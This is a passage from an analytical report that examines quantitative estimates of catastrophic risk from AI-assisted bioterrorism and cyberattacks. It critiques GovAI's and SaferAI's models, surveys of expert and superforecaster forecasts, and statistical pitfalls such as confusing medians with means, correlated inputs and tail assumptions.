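| Attempts per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 | |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, today | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.14% |

GovAI's published totals are 0.15% and 1.05%. They differ slightly from the results of multiplying central values because GovAI simulates the whole range of each input.

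GovAI's summary tables mislabel the operational factor. They describe it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who get through. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the label's meaning gets 0.18% for today, which is close enough to the correct figure to hide the mistake, and 2.7% for the AI scenario, which is more than twice the correct figure. The estimate for today barely changes because the error understates the danger from PhDs and overstates the danger from everyone else, and the two effects almost cancel.

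In the AI scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newcomers come from groups that are less likely to attempt an attack. PhDs are a minority of the capable people today, yet they account for about three-quarters of the risk because GovAI thinks they are ten times as likely to try as other graduates. The AI scenario only doubles the number of capable PhDs.

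GovAI also doubled the attempt rates of graduates and others, reasoning that more people will try something that looks feasible. With the old rates, the annual chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7%, roughly four times today's. Much of the sevenfold rise therefore comes from a judgement about motive, which no laboratory trial would test.

### Medians and means in the simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every input from its range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. GovAI does this 100,000 times and reports the median and the 90% range, which is 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% a year for the AI scenario. More draws would hardly change these numbers, because the ranges are wide due to uncertainty about the inputs, not sampling error.

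GovAI's baseline of 2,000 "expected deaths" a year is easy to misread, because it is the median of the simulated results and "expected" normally refers to the mean. This is why it is lower than 3,750, which is 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths. The 2.5 million is close to a mean. GovAI's range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, and a lognormal distribution with that 90% range has a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million.

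The same gap between mean and median appears in any input whose range spans a factor of 100, such as the attempt rate for PhDs, and about three-quarters of the random draws fall below the mean. When several such inputs are independent, their ratios of mean to median multiply, so the gap grows with each uncertain input in the chain.

GovAI does not publish the means of its main results, but its ranges allow a rough reconstruction if the results are approximately lognormal.

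| | Published median | Approximate mean |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, today | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.05% | 2.6% |
| Deaths per year, today | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 | 58,000 |

The mean is the right figure for next year's risk, as it was for the attempt rate. On this reconstruction, AI adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year, about four times the 12,000 in GovAI's summary. The earlier ceiling on the added civilisation-scale risk, 1 in 67,000 a year, treated the 12,000 as a mean. Using 50,000 instead raises the ceiling to 1 in 16,000 a year, which still depends on GovAI's range for deaths being right.

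The medians for separate groups also need not sum to the median for all groups together. GovAI's central estimates of the annual chance of an attempt are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others, which total 0.5%, but its central estimate for an attempt by anybody is 1%. The gap is not necessarily a mistake, because each group has a small chance of being far more dangerous than its median, and the chance that at least one of the three is that dangerous is larger.

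Means have a weakness too, because they can depend on draws that nobody finds plausible. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so a long enough simulation will produce an epidemic that kills more people than exist. In an example for its reviewers, GovAI caps the death toll at 10 million, which removes only the top 5% of draws but lowers the mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. Capping deaths at the world's population is always safe, but any lower cap needs justification because it assumes a limit on how bad an epidemic can get.

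### Links between skill, motive and success

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose 1% of graduates could do the laboratory work and 20% of all graduates could get past the practical obstacles. If the two abilities were unrelated, 0.2% could do both. But those who could do the laboratory work are probably unusually capable or determined, and perhaps 60% of them could also get past the obstacles. The figure would then be 0.6%, and it could not exceed 1% however closely the two abilities were related.

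GovAI recognises this problem and raises the probability of operational success by judgement instead of modelling the correlation. Its text describes an increase from about 20% to 50%, but its tables use 26% for everyone except PhDs. Using 50% raises the rebuilt baseline from 0.16% to 0.20% and the AI scenario from 1.1% to 2.0%. GovAI also notes that no adjustment is needed if success in the laboratory is mostly luck, because it then reveals little about the person. Several reviewers doubted that anyone could estimate this factor usefully.

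GovAI warned its reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency of long chains of probabilities to give answers that are too low because people forget to condition each step on the previous ones. The fallacy is a danger here, but a long chain can also give an answer that is too high. If the most skilled people rarely want to attack because they have the most to lose, as Amodei suggests, multiplying average skill by average motive overestimates the risk.

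The estimator's errors in different inputs may also be correlated. If laboratory work is easier than GovAI thinks, attempts may also be more common than it thinks, because people try things that look easy.

| Correlation between the two inputs (on a log scale) | Median of the product | Mean of the product |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 19 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 |

The correlation changes the mean by a factor of 50 across the rows but leaves the median the same, so a reader who looks only at medians will miss its effect.

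Escalation also involves uncertainty that is shared across attacks. GovAI gets its 20% by multiplying a 40% chance that at least one known pathogen would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. (The product is 16%, which GovAI rounds up.) Whether a suitable pathogen is known is the same for every attacker, so ten attacks would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one epidemic, compared with 83% if their outcomes were independent.

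### From an epidemic to the working threshold

An epidemic can kill more than 10,000 people and still fall far short of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe on that scale, an estimator has to replace the model's last factor with the share of such epidemics that would cross the threshold.

GovAI's range for deaths cannot be used to estimate that share. If the range is treated as a lognormal distribution, the chance of 800 million deaths is about one in a million per epidemic. In another scenario, where AI also helps to identify new pathogens, GovAI raises the top of the range from 10 million deaths to 100 million. The same calculation then gives a chance of 0.4%, more than 4,000 times as high. GovAI chose these ranges to describe ordinary epidemics, and none of its evidence tests them at 800 million deaths.

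The power laws in the previous section are a better starting point. About half of the epidemics in GovAI's baseline range kill more than a million people. Of those, between 0.13% (if α is 1) and 3.5% (if α is 0.5) would kill more than 800 million, or roughly 0.07% to 1.8% of all the epidemics. An illustrative range of 0.1% to 3% is slightly higher, to allow for an attacker who is trying to do as much harm as possible.

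If AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic to 1.05%, the median estimate, this range puts the annual chance of a civilisation-scale attack between 1 in 95,000 and 1 in 3,200. Using the mean estimate of 2.6% instead gives a range of 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 1,300. These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

A single figure requires the mean of each input. If 0.1% to 3% is a 90% range on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 0.9%, and multiplying that by the other mean, 2.6%, gives roughly 1 in 4,000 a year. Multiplying the two medians would give 1 in 17,000. The 1 in 4,000 figure exceeds the ceiling of 1 in 16,000 because the power law includes enormous epidemics that GovAI's range for deaths practically rules out, so an estimator can't accept both the power law and that range.

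These figures also apply only if AI has passed GovAI's test. An earlier illustration used a 30% chance that current models pass it, and only a modest increase in the number of capable people if they don't. Weighting the two cases gives an annual chance of about 1% for an epidemic and 1 in 10,000 for a civilisation-scale attack. The second figure equals the invented hazard rate in the first worked example, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support either number.

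The total leaves out a good deal:

- Organised groups. The estimate based on Hadshar's single strong case was 0.02 groups a year with the organisation and the will, more than twice the 0.008 attempts a year that the rebuilt baseline implies for lone attackers.
- States, which have far more capability and could match that rate even if each very rarely attacked.
- Cyberattacks, which need their own calculation.
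- Changes in the response. Better detection or faster vaccines would lower the share of epidemics that reach the threshold, and several attacks at once could raise it.
- Safeguards on AI models, because GovAI deliberately estimates the risk before any new ones.

Most of these omissions make the figure too low as an estimate of total risk. Accounting for better responses and safeguards would lower the figure, but nobody has measured either well enough to say by how much.

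### Which input moves the answer most

The simplest sensitivity test is to move one input from the bottom of its range to the top while holding the others fixed. The table shows the results for the rebuilt baseline of 0.16%. Each test changes the input for all three groups of people together, and the middle column gives the range for PhDs as an example.

| Input | Range for PhDs | Annual chance of an epidemic |
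|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.02% to 1.8% |
| Laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 0.03% to 0.45% |
| Number of people | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.05% to 0.40% |
| Escalation | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.32% |
| Operational success | 40% to 100% | 0.09% to 0.29% |

The attempt rate contributes by far the most uncertainty. For PhDs, the top of the range for the chance of an epidemic is about 360 times the bottom. Knowing their exact attempt rate would reduce that ratio to about 39, while knowing their exact chance of success in the laboratory would reduce it only to about 220. Trials of AI in laboratories are still worth running because they are feasible, whereas nobody can reliably survey would-be mass murderers to learn the attempt rate. But even a perfect trial would leave most of the uncertainty.

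Changing one input at a time misses the effect of changing several together. When GovAI raised science graduates' chance of laboratory success to 10%, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their attempt rate, to one per million, left it below 33,000, but raising both took it above 100,000. An AI system that makes the laboratory work easier and an attack more attractive could therefore add far more risk than testing the two effects separately would indicate.

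Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) put their own numbers into the model. Their uncertainty grew with each step towards harm. Their typical ranges spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

The ranking changes at the civilisation-scale threshold. The attempt rate is uncertain by a factor of about 100, but the share of epidemics that reach 800 million deaths is uncertain by a factor of more than 30,000, from one in a million on GovAI's baseline range to 3% at the top of the illustrative range. The final estimate therefore depends most on the shape of the tail, which is the input with the least direct evidence.

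### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

The non-profit SaferAI has developed a similar method and applied it to cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
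3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. With the AI available in October 2025, expected losses rose in seven scenarios but fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies.

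The two falls in estimated risk probably reflect how the estimates were made more than how AI affects attackers. Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. An AI model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. In the two scenarios where the risk fell, the model's answers included the possibility that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Narrowing a range of 0.03 to 3 to one of 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the median at 0.3 but cuts the mean by more than half, so the estimated risk can fall even if nobody expects AI to hinder a typical attack.

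For the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI of October 2025 is also a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026. The study's other setting, an AI that can solve every task in its two benchmarks, is probably closer to current models, and the estimated losses there were higher.

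GovAI's model would be better if, like this method's simulation, it took all its factors from one expert at a time, which keeps pessimistic answers together. Suppose one expert answers 1 for each of two factors and another answers 10 for each. Keeping each expert's answers together gives products of 1 and 100, with a mean of 50.5. Mixing the two experts' answers at random gives a mean of about 30.

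The sensitivity results also differ from GovAI's. All four factors contributed to the uncertainty, and no single one drove the increase across the nine scenarios. Researchers can roughly count attackers and attempts because cybercrime is common, but nobody has ever observed the lone attack that GovAI models.

These steps do not give the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, because their output is an expected annual loss in dollars. An expected loss of $10 billion could come from a thousand attacks that cost $10 million each, or from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The simulated spread does not distinguish these cases, because it describes uncertainty about the average loss rather than variation from year to year. A 5% chance that the average exceeds some figure is therefore different from a 5% chance that losses exceed it in a given year. Murray and colleagues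 recommend modelling the extreme tail separately.

They also favoured kinds of attack common in the past, left out entirely new ones and did not model how defenders would adapt. Two scenarios involve sabotage of critical infrastructure, but each concerns attacks on individual facilities. A lasting breakdown of institutions would require many facilities to fail together and stay down for months, and the models do not estimate how likely that is.

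## Using the forecasts of experts and generalists

A model built from separate factors can be checked against forecasts of the whole outcome. Researchers have collected such forecasts from subject experts and from generalists with good forecasting records. The headline figures from the three surveys below range from 0.01% to 21% because the surveys covered very different outcomes and periods.

### Three surveys

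The earlier figures for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study. The median forecast of 46 experts for 2028 was 0.3% without conditions and 1.5% if AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026. The 22 superforecasters gave similar forecasts.

The experts also forecast the risk with safeguards in place. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. But in this scenario the weights of the most advanced models were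 also kept closed. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by only a few months, so the 0.4% applies to a world with tighter controls than the real one.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022, used the 10% threshold. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that engineered pathogens would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 0.01% and 1%. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers asked these questions in a separate survey, without asking for written reasons, because discussing them might have spread dangerous ideas. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, so its figures are a poor guide to the present risk.

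The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of four for catastrophe and a factor of 100 for extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction. This is about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the experts. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether survivors could recover, which matters much less for a civilisation-scale threshold.

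*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause over five years. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average weight on the top level, "catastrophic", was 21% (95% interval 15% to 27.5%) if governments and companies did nothing new, and 12% if they took pragmatic measures.

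### Putting the forecasts on one scale

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, and a 12% chance is just over 2.5% a year. The closest figures from the 2025 biosecurity survey are 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them, so the Delphi experts seem to put the risk roughly four to six times as high.

Much of that gap could come from the Delphi study's broad definition of a catastrophe. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a civil war or a blackout across several countries would each count. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" without mentioning financial losses in its opening summary. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) lists deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives.

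NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, a tenth of the financial criterion. If an attack of that size happens once a decade, and attacks ten times as costly are three to ten times as rare, the chance of a $100 billion attack is 1% to 3% a year even without further help from AI. The experts were judging harm over the whole five years, so the losses may not have to come from a single attack. Cybercrime that cost $20 billion a year would then reach the threshold.

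Broad definitions raise other forecasts too. In October 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus probability of 7% that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. That is about 1.7% a year, but the question includes epidemics among animals and plants.

Two newer sets of forecasts use the 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the institute's expert panel with four leading AI models. In May and June 2026 the experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on that scale by 2050. In September the models' median forecast was 6%, and their individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Both questions cover loss of control as well as attacks.

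The table converts these forecasts to an average annual chance that at least 10% of humanity dies. For the surveys with lower thresholds, it uses power laws with α between 0.5 and 1. The Delphi row also relies on a guess that a tenth of the 21% involves mass deaths.

| Forecasters | Cause | Annual chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | engineered pathogens | 1 in 9,700 |
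| Biorisk experts, 2022 | engineered pathogens | 1 in 2,600 |
| Biosecurity experts, 2025, if AI reached the set abilities | human-caused epidemics | 1 in 530,000 to 1 in 6,000 |
| Delphi experts, 2025, no new measures | weapons and cyberattacks | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 6,000 |
| Expert panel, 2026, to 2050 | AI, including loss of control | 1 in 1,200 |
| AI models, 2026, to 2050 | AI, including loss of control | 1 in 390 |

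The Delphi experts' forecasts no longer stand out. The ranges from the two 2025 surveys now overlap almost completely, but only because the assumed tail is so uncertain. Where two groups answered nearly the same question, their medians differ by a factor of three or four.

Individual forecasters disagree far more than group medians do. In a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a difference of at least a factor of 200, even though everyone had read the same definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the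 variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

An average over decades also hides the trend. The AI models forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within twelve months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030. These forecasts imply a risk of about 0.14% a year after the first year, fourteen times the first-year risk. Rapid growth in the number of capable actors could explain the increase, but so could inconsistent treatment of short and long periods.

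### The forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI models can do in tests. Most participants in the 2025 biosecurity survey expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of their answers.

The 2022 tournament produced the same pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to one of those results, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

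Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, so this record does not justify raising every risk forecast. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025. The median forecast was that 27% of beginners with AI would complete the three core tasks, but 5.2% did. Superforecasters predicted 16% and virologists 40%, although the groups were too small to show that one was reliably better at forecasting. Forecasters overestimated how much high test scores would help a beginner in the laboratory, even though they had underestimated the scores themselves.

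After seeing the trial's results, the panel expected a repeat of it to find success rates of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A new trial could check this within months. The 2030 figure looks low given how quickly models have improved since mid-2025.

An estimator can't assume that a conditional forecast still applies once its condition has been met. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, AI had matched the virologists, which was one of the conditions that had raised the earlier panel's median to 1.5%. Yet the new panel's median was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. The panels had different members, which may explain some of the difference. But people who imagine AI passing a difficult test may also imagine many other advances. They may worry less if it passes and little else seems to have changed.

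AI forecasters do not yet solve this problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

### Who was asked, and whether anyone can judge tiny probabilities

The 2022 "biorisk experts" were a small and unusual group. Williams reports that eight of the 14 were graduate students and that only seven completed the final survey. The organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. *We don't know how concerned experts are*, a critique of such surveys, argues that nobody should rely much on this one in forming their views. It goes too far in describing the experts as people who had not finished their education, since some were doctors and policy researchers, but seven answers are too few to represent a profession.

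The Delphi panel was larger, but only 84 of its members claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. People could also nominate themselves for the panel. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. If those who answered averaged 21% and the rest would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 8%. Nobody knows what the others would have said, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than their peers.

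The Delphi study's answer format may also have raised its figures. Respondents had to divide 100 points among five boxes, and some may have left a few points in the top box simply because it was there. Even with pragmatic measures, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including people's exposure to toxic content.

Scoring forecasts against events works poorly for rare catastrophes, because years without one barely help to distinguish between forecasts. Ten years without an epidemic would favour a forecast of 0.03% a year over one of 0.3% by a factor of only 1.03.

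A good record on other questions is also not enough to decide whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the tournament forecasters' accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

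Comparing forecasts at different thresholds can show whether they are consistent. The 2022 superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens is equivalent to 1 in 9,700 a year, and the 2025 baseline for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year. If both are right, about one such epidemic in 29 kills 800 million people, which requires an α of 0.38. With the α of 0.71 that Marani and colleagues found for natural epidemics, the proportion would be about one in 590. Forecasters may expect engineered diseases to have a much fatter tail, but it seems at least as likely that people struggle to give low enough probabilities for very improbable catastrophes.

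### Means and medians when pooling forecasts

The Delphi study reports means while the other two surveys report medians, which may explain part of the remaining gap. If three-quarters of a panel say 5% and the rest say 69%, the mean is 21% but the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the typical expert's figure may be well below the mean.

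The choice of average can greatly affect the combined forecast. If five forecasters gave probabilities of 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median would be 0.3%, the geometric mean 0.27% and the ordinary mean 2.3%. If the highest forecast were 1% instead of 10%, the ordinary mean would fall to 0.5% and the median would not change.

On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's. This is a good reason to use medians for ordinary questions but a weaker one for rare disasters, where one correct warning may be more useful than many reassuring forecasts.

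The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If the highest forecasts come from carelessness or a misread question, the median limits their influence. If each forecast reflects a worldview that is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is correct, for the same reason that the mean hazard rate determines next year's risk. Anyone who can't tell which is true should calculate both, then examine the reasons behind the highest forecasts, because those forecasts largely determine the mean.

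A large panel also contains less information than its size suggests. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the panel is worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 68 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Such a correlation is easy to believe when most of them have read the same few studies.

### Combining a survey with a model

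GovAI's model of lone attackers is not independent of the 2025 biosecurity survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The survey's answers helped to set the model's attempt rates, and Luca Righetti, who built the model, also worked on the survey. Averaging their estimates would therefore count some of the same judgements twice, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

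Suppose the model and the survey each have a 90% range from a tenth of their central estimate to ten times it. If their errors were independent, averaging the two on a logarithmic scale would narrow the range to a factor of about 5 in each direction. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the factor would still be about 9, so the second source would add very little.

One way to reduce the overlap is to take the baseline risk from the survey and only the relative change from the model. GovAI's scenario multiplies the risk from lone attackers by seven. If half of the survey's 0.3% baseline comes from lone attackers, that half rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and the total becomes 1.2%. Multiplying the whole 0.3% by seven would give 2.1%, but that would also apply a model of lone attackers to states, organised groups and laboratory accidents.

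The 1.2% is close to the 1.25% and 1.5% that the surveyed experts gave, but some of their own answers are among the model's inputs. Parry and colleagues' later survey is a more independent check. Their median forecaster put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of participants in a future trial succeeded at the laboratory tasks, and at 1.3% if 50% did, so a tenfold rise in laboratory success roughly quadrupled the forecast risk. In GovAI's scenario, laboratory success also rises about tenfold, and the combined estimate quadruples from 0.3% to 1.2%. This match is mildly encouraging, but it depends on the guess that lone attackers account for half of the baseline.

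An estimator can also count a single experiment twice. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results of the laboratory trial, the median risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so lowering the 0.2% again because the trial found little benefit from AI would be double counting. The forecasts also moved closer together at that stage, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so the narrower range doesn't measure how much they learned from the trial. The AI models' forecasts raise a similar problem, because they may already draw on the surveys an estimator wants to check them against.

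## Judging whether an estimate is good enough to act on

Estimates from models and surveys so far differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more, so anyone acting on one needs to know which faults to look for. The two quickest to find are a median presented as a mean and an assumption that attackers won't adapt to new defences.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

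P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. The table keeps the same assumptions about flaws and changes only the stated risk.

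| Stated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 10,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 11 times higher |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 9% higher |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 101 | 1% lower |

Comparing an estimate with the chance of an error in its reasoning is most useful when the estimate is very low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who was asked about the danger of black holes from the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance of an error in the physicist's reasoning must be vastly greater than that.

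Serious errors are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. Estimates of attack risk are no more accurate. GovAI's main text overstates the rate of assassination plots fortyfold, and Shovelain and Turchin's table shows the risk rising much too quickly.

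Checking the arithmetic finds only some of these errors. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers understood the physics but left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Similarly, someone could multiply N, r, s and q correctly and still get a wrong estimate because a power law stops applying at large death tolls.

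Assuming only a 1% chance of a serious flaw is far too optimistic for an estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year, like the illustrative one built from GovAI's model. If the chance of a flaw is 50% and the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000 a year, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,800. But a flaw could also mean that the true risk is close to zero, in which case the overall risk halves to 1 in 20,000. An estimate of this size, unlike one in a billion, could be substantially wrong in either direction.

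A second argument helps if it can fail independently of the first, so two arguments that rely on the same survey answers may be worth little more than one. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculation, and that a team of devil's advocates try to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it neutrally. They also suggest testing a model by comparing its predictions about smaller, more common disasters with what happens. Researchers can do this every year for a model of cybercrime but mostly can't for a model of engineered epidemics.

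### Missing routes and long chains

An estimate can be correct about everything it covers and still be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examines six kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, and geopolitical and environmental risks. A reader can use a list like this to check which risks an estimate covers. GovAI says that it covers one narrow route, and that anthrax and misuse by states need separate analysis.

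Combinations of routes are easier to overlook. Willis and colleagues list nuclear war among the existing risks that AI could amplify. A cyberattack that helped start a nuclear war could kill 800 million people, but neither a model of epidemics nor a model of power cuts would include this route.

One way to allow for missing routes is to judge what share of the total risk the listed ones account for. If the listed routes add up to 1 in 10,000 a year and make up between half and nine-tenths of the total risk, the total is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 9,000 a year. That correction is modest compared with the uncertainty about death tolls, unless one of the missing routes carries more risk than all the listed ones combined.

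Adding up routes that overlap makes an estimate too high. In the Delphi survey, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but if all 18 described the same few events, the chance could be as low as 10%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the risks into one figure for this reason.

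Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give too low an estimate even if the estimator avoids the multiple-stage fallacy. If an attack requires ten steps and an estimator gives each a 50% chance, the product is about 1 in 1,000. At 70% each, it is about 1 in 35, and few people can tell a 50% step from a 70% one. Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. If they can attempt each step in two independent ways, each with a 50% chance of working, the product rises to about 1 in 18.

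An estimator can test for this by merging the steps into three or four larger ones and estimating each directly, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. If the merged and original versions differ by a factor of ten, at least one set of probabilities is wrong, and comparing them usually shows which step to re-examine.

A long argument for safety has the same weakness, because every step has to be right. An analysis behind the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the annual risk of the collider destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

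### The record of a surviving world

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that observed frequencies understate the true frequency of catastrophes that destroy their observers, because no one survives to record them. In the paper, the "anthropic shadow" means the histories that nobody could have lived to observe.

The collider's safety case had this gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural high-energy collisions, but anyone alive to read the report would have observed that survival however high the risk was. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem. Their corrected method still gave a risk of less than one in a trillion a year.

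Survivors tend to have seen fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, an effect called the anthropic shadow. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk, because surviving at all is evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose 1,000 worlds average four disasters a century and another 1,000 average one, and each disaster has a 50% chance of killing everyone. About 147 worlds in the first group and 184 in the second would face exactly two disasters in a century. A quarter of those worlds would survive both, leaving about 37 and 46. The chance of survival cancels out because the ratio between the groups is the same as before anyone died, so survivors who count two disasters should draw the same conclusion about the rate as a visitor from a planet that was never at risk.

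The reply assumes that one's own survival can be treated as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute. The dispute matters little at the threshold of 10% of humanity, because about 7 billion people would be left to record the catastrophe, just as survivors recorded the Black Death. Survivorship bias is a more serious concern for estimates of extinction, particularly those that infer safety from a long history without catastrophe.

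### Whether to use such numbers at all

Some critics think governments should not rely on these probabilities, however carefully they are checked. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only from similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. They find no similar events and no such theory for human extinction caused by AI.

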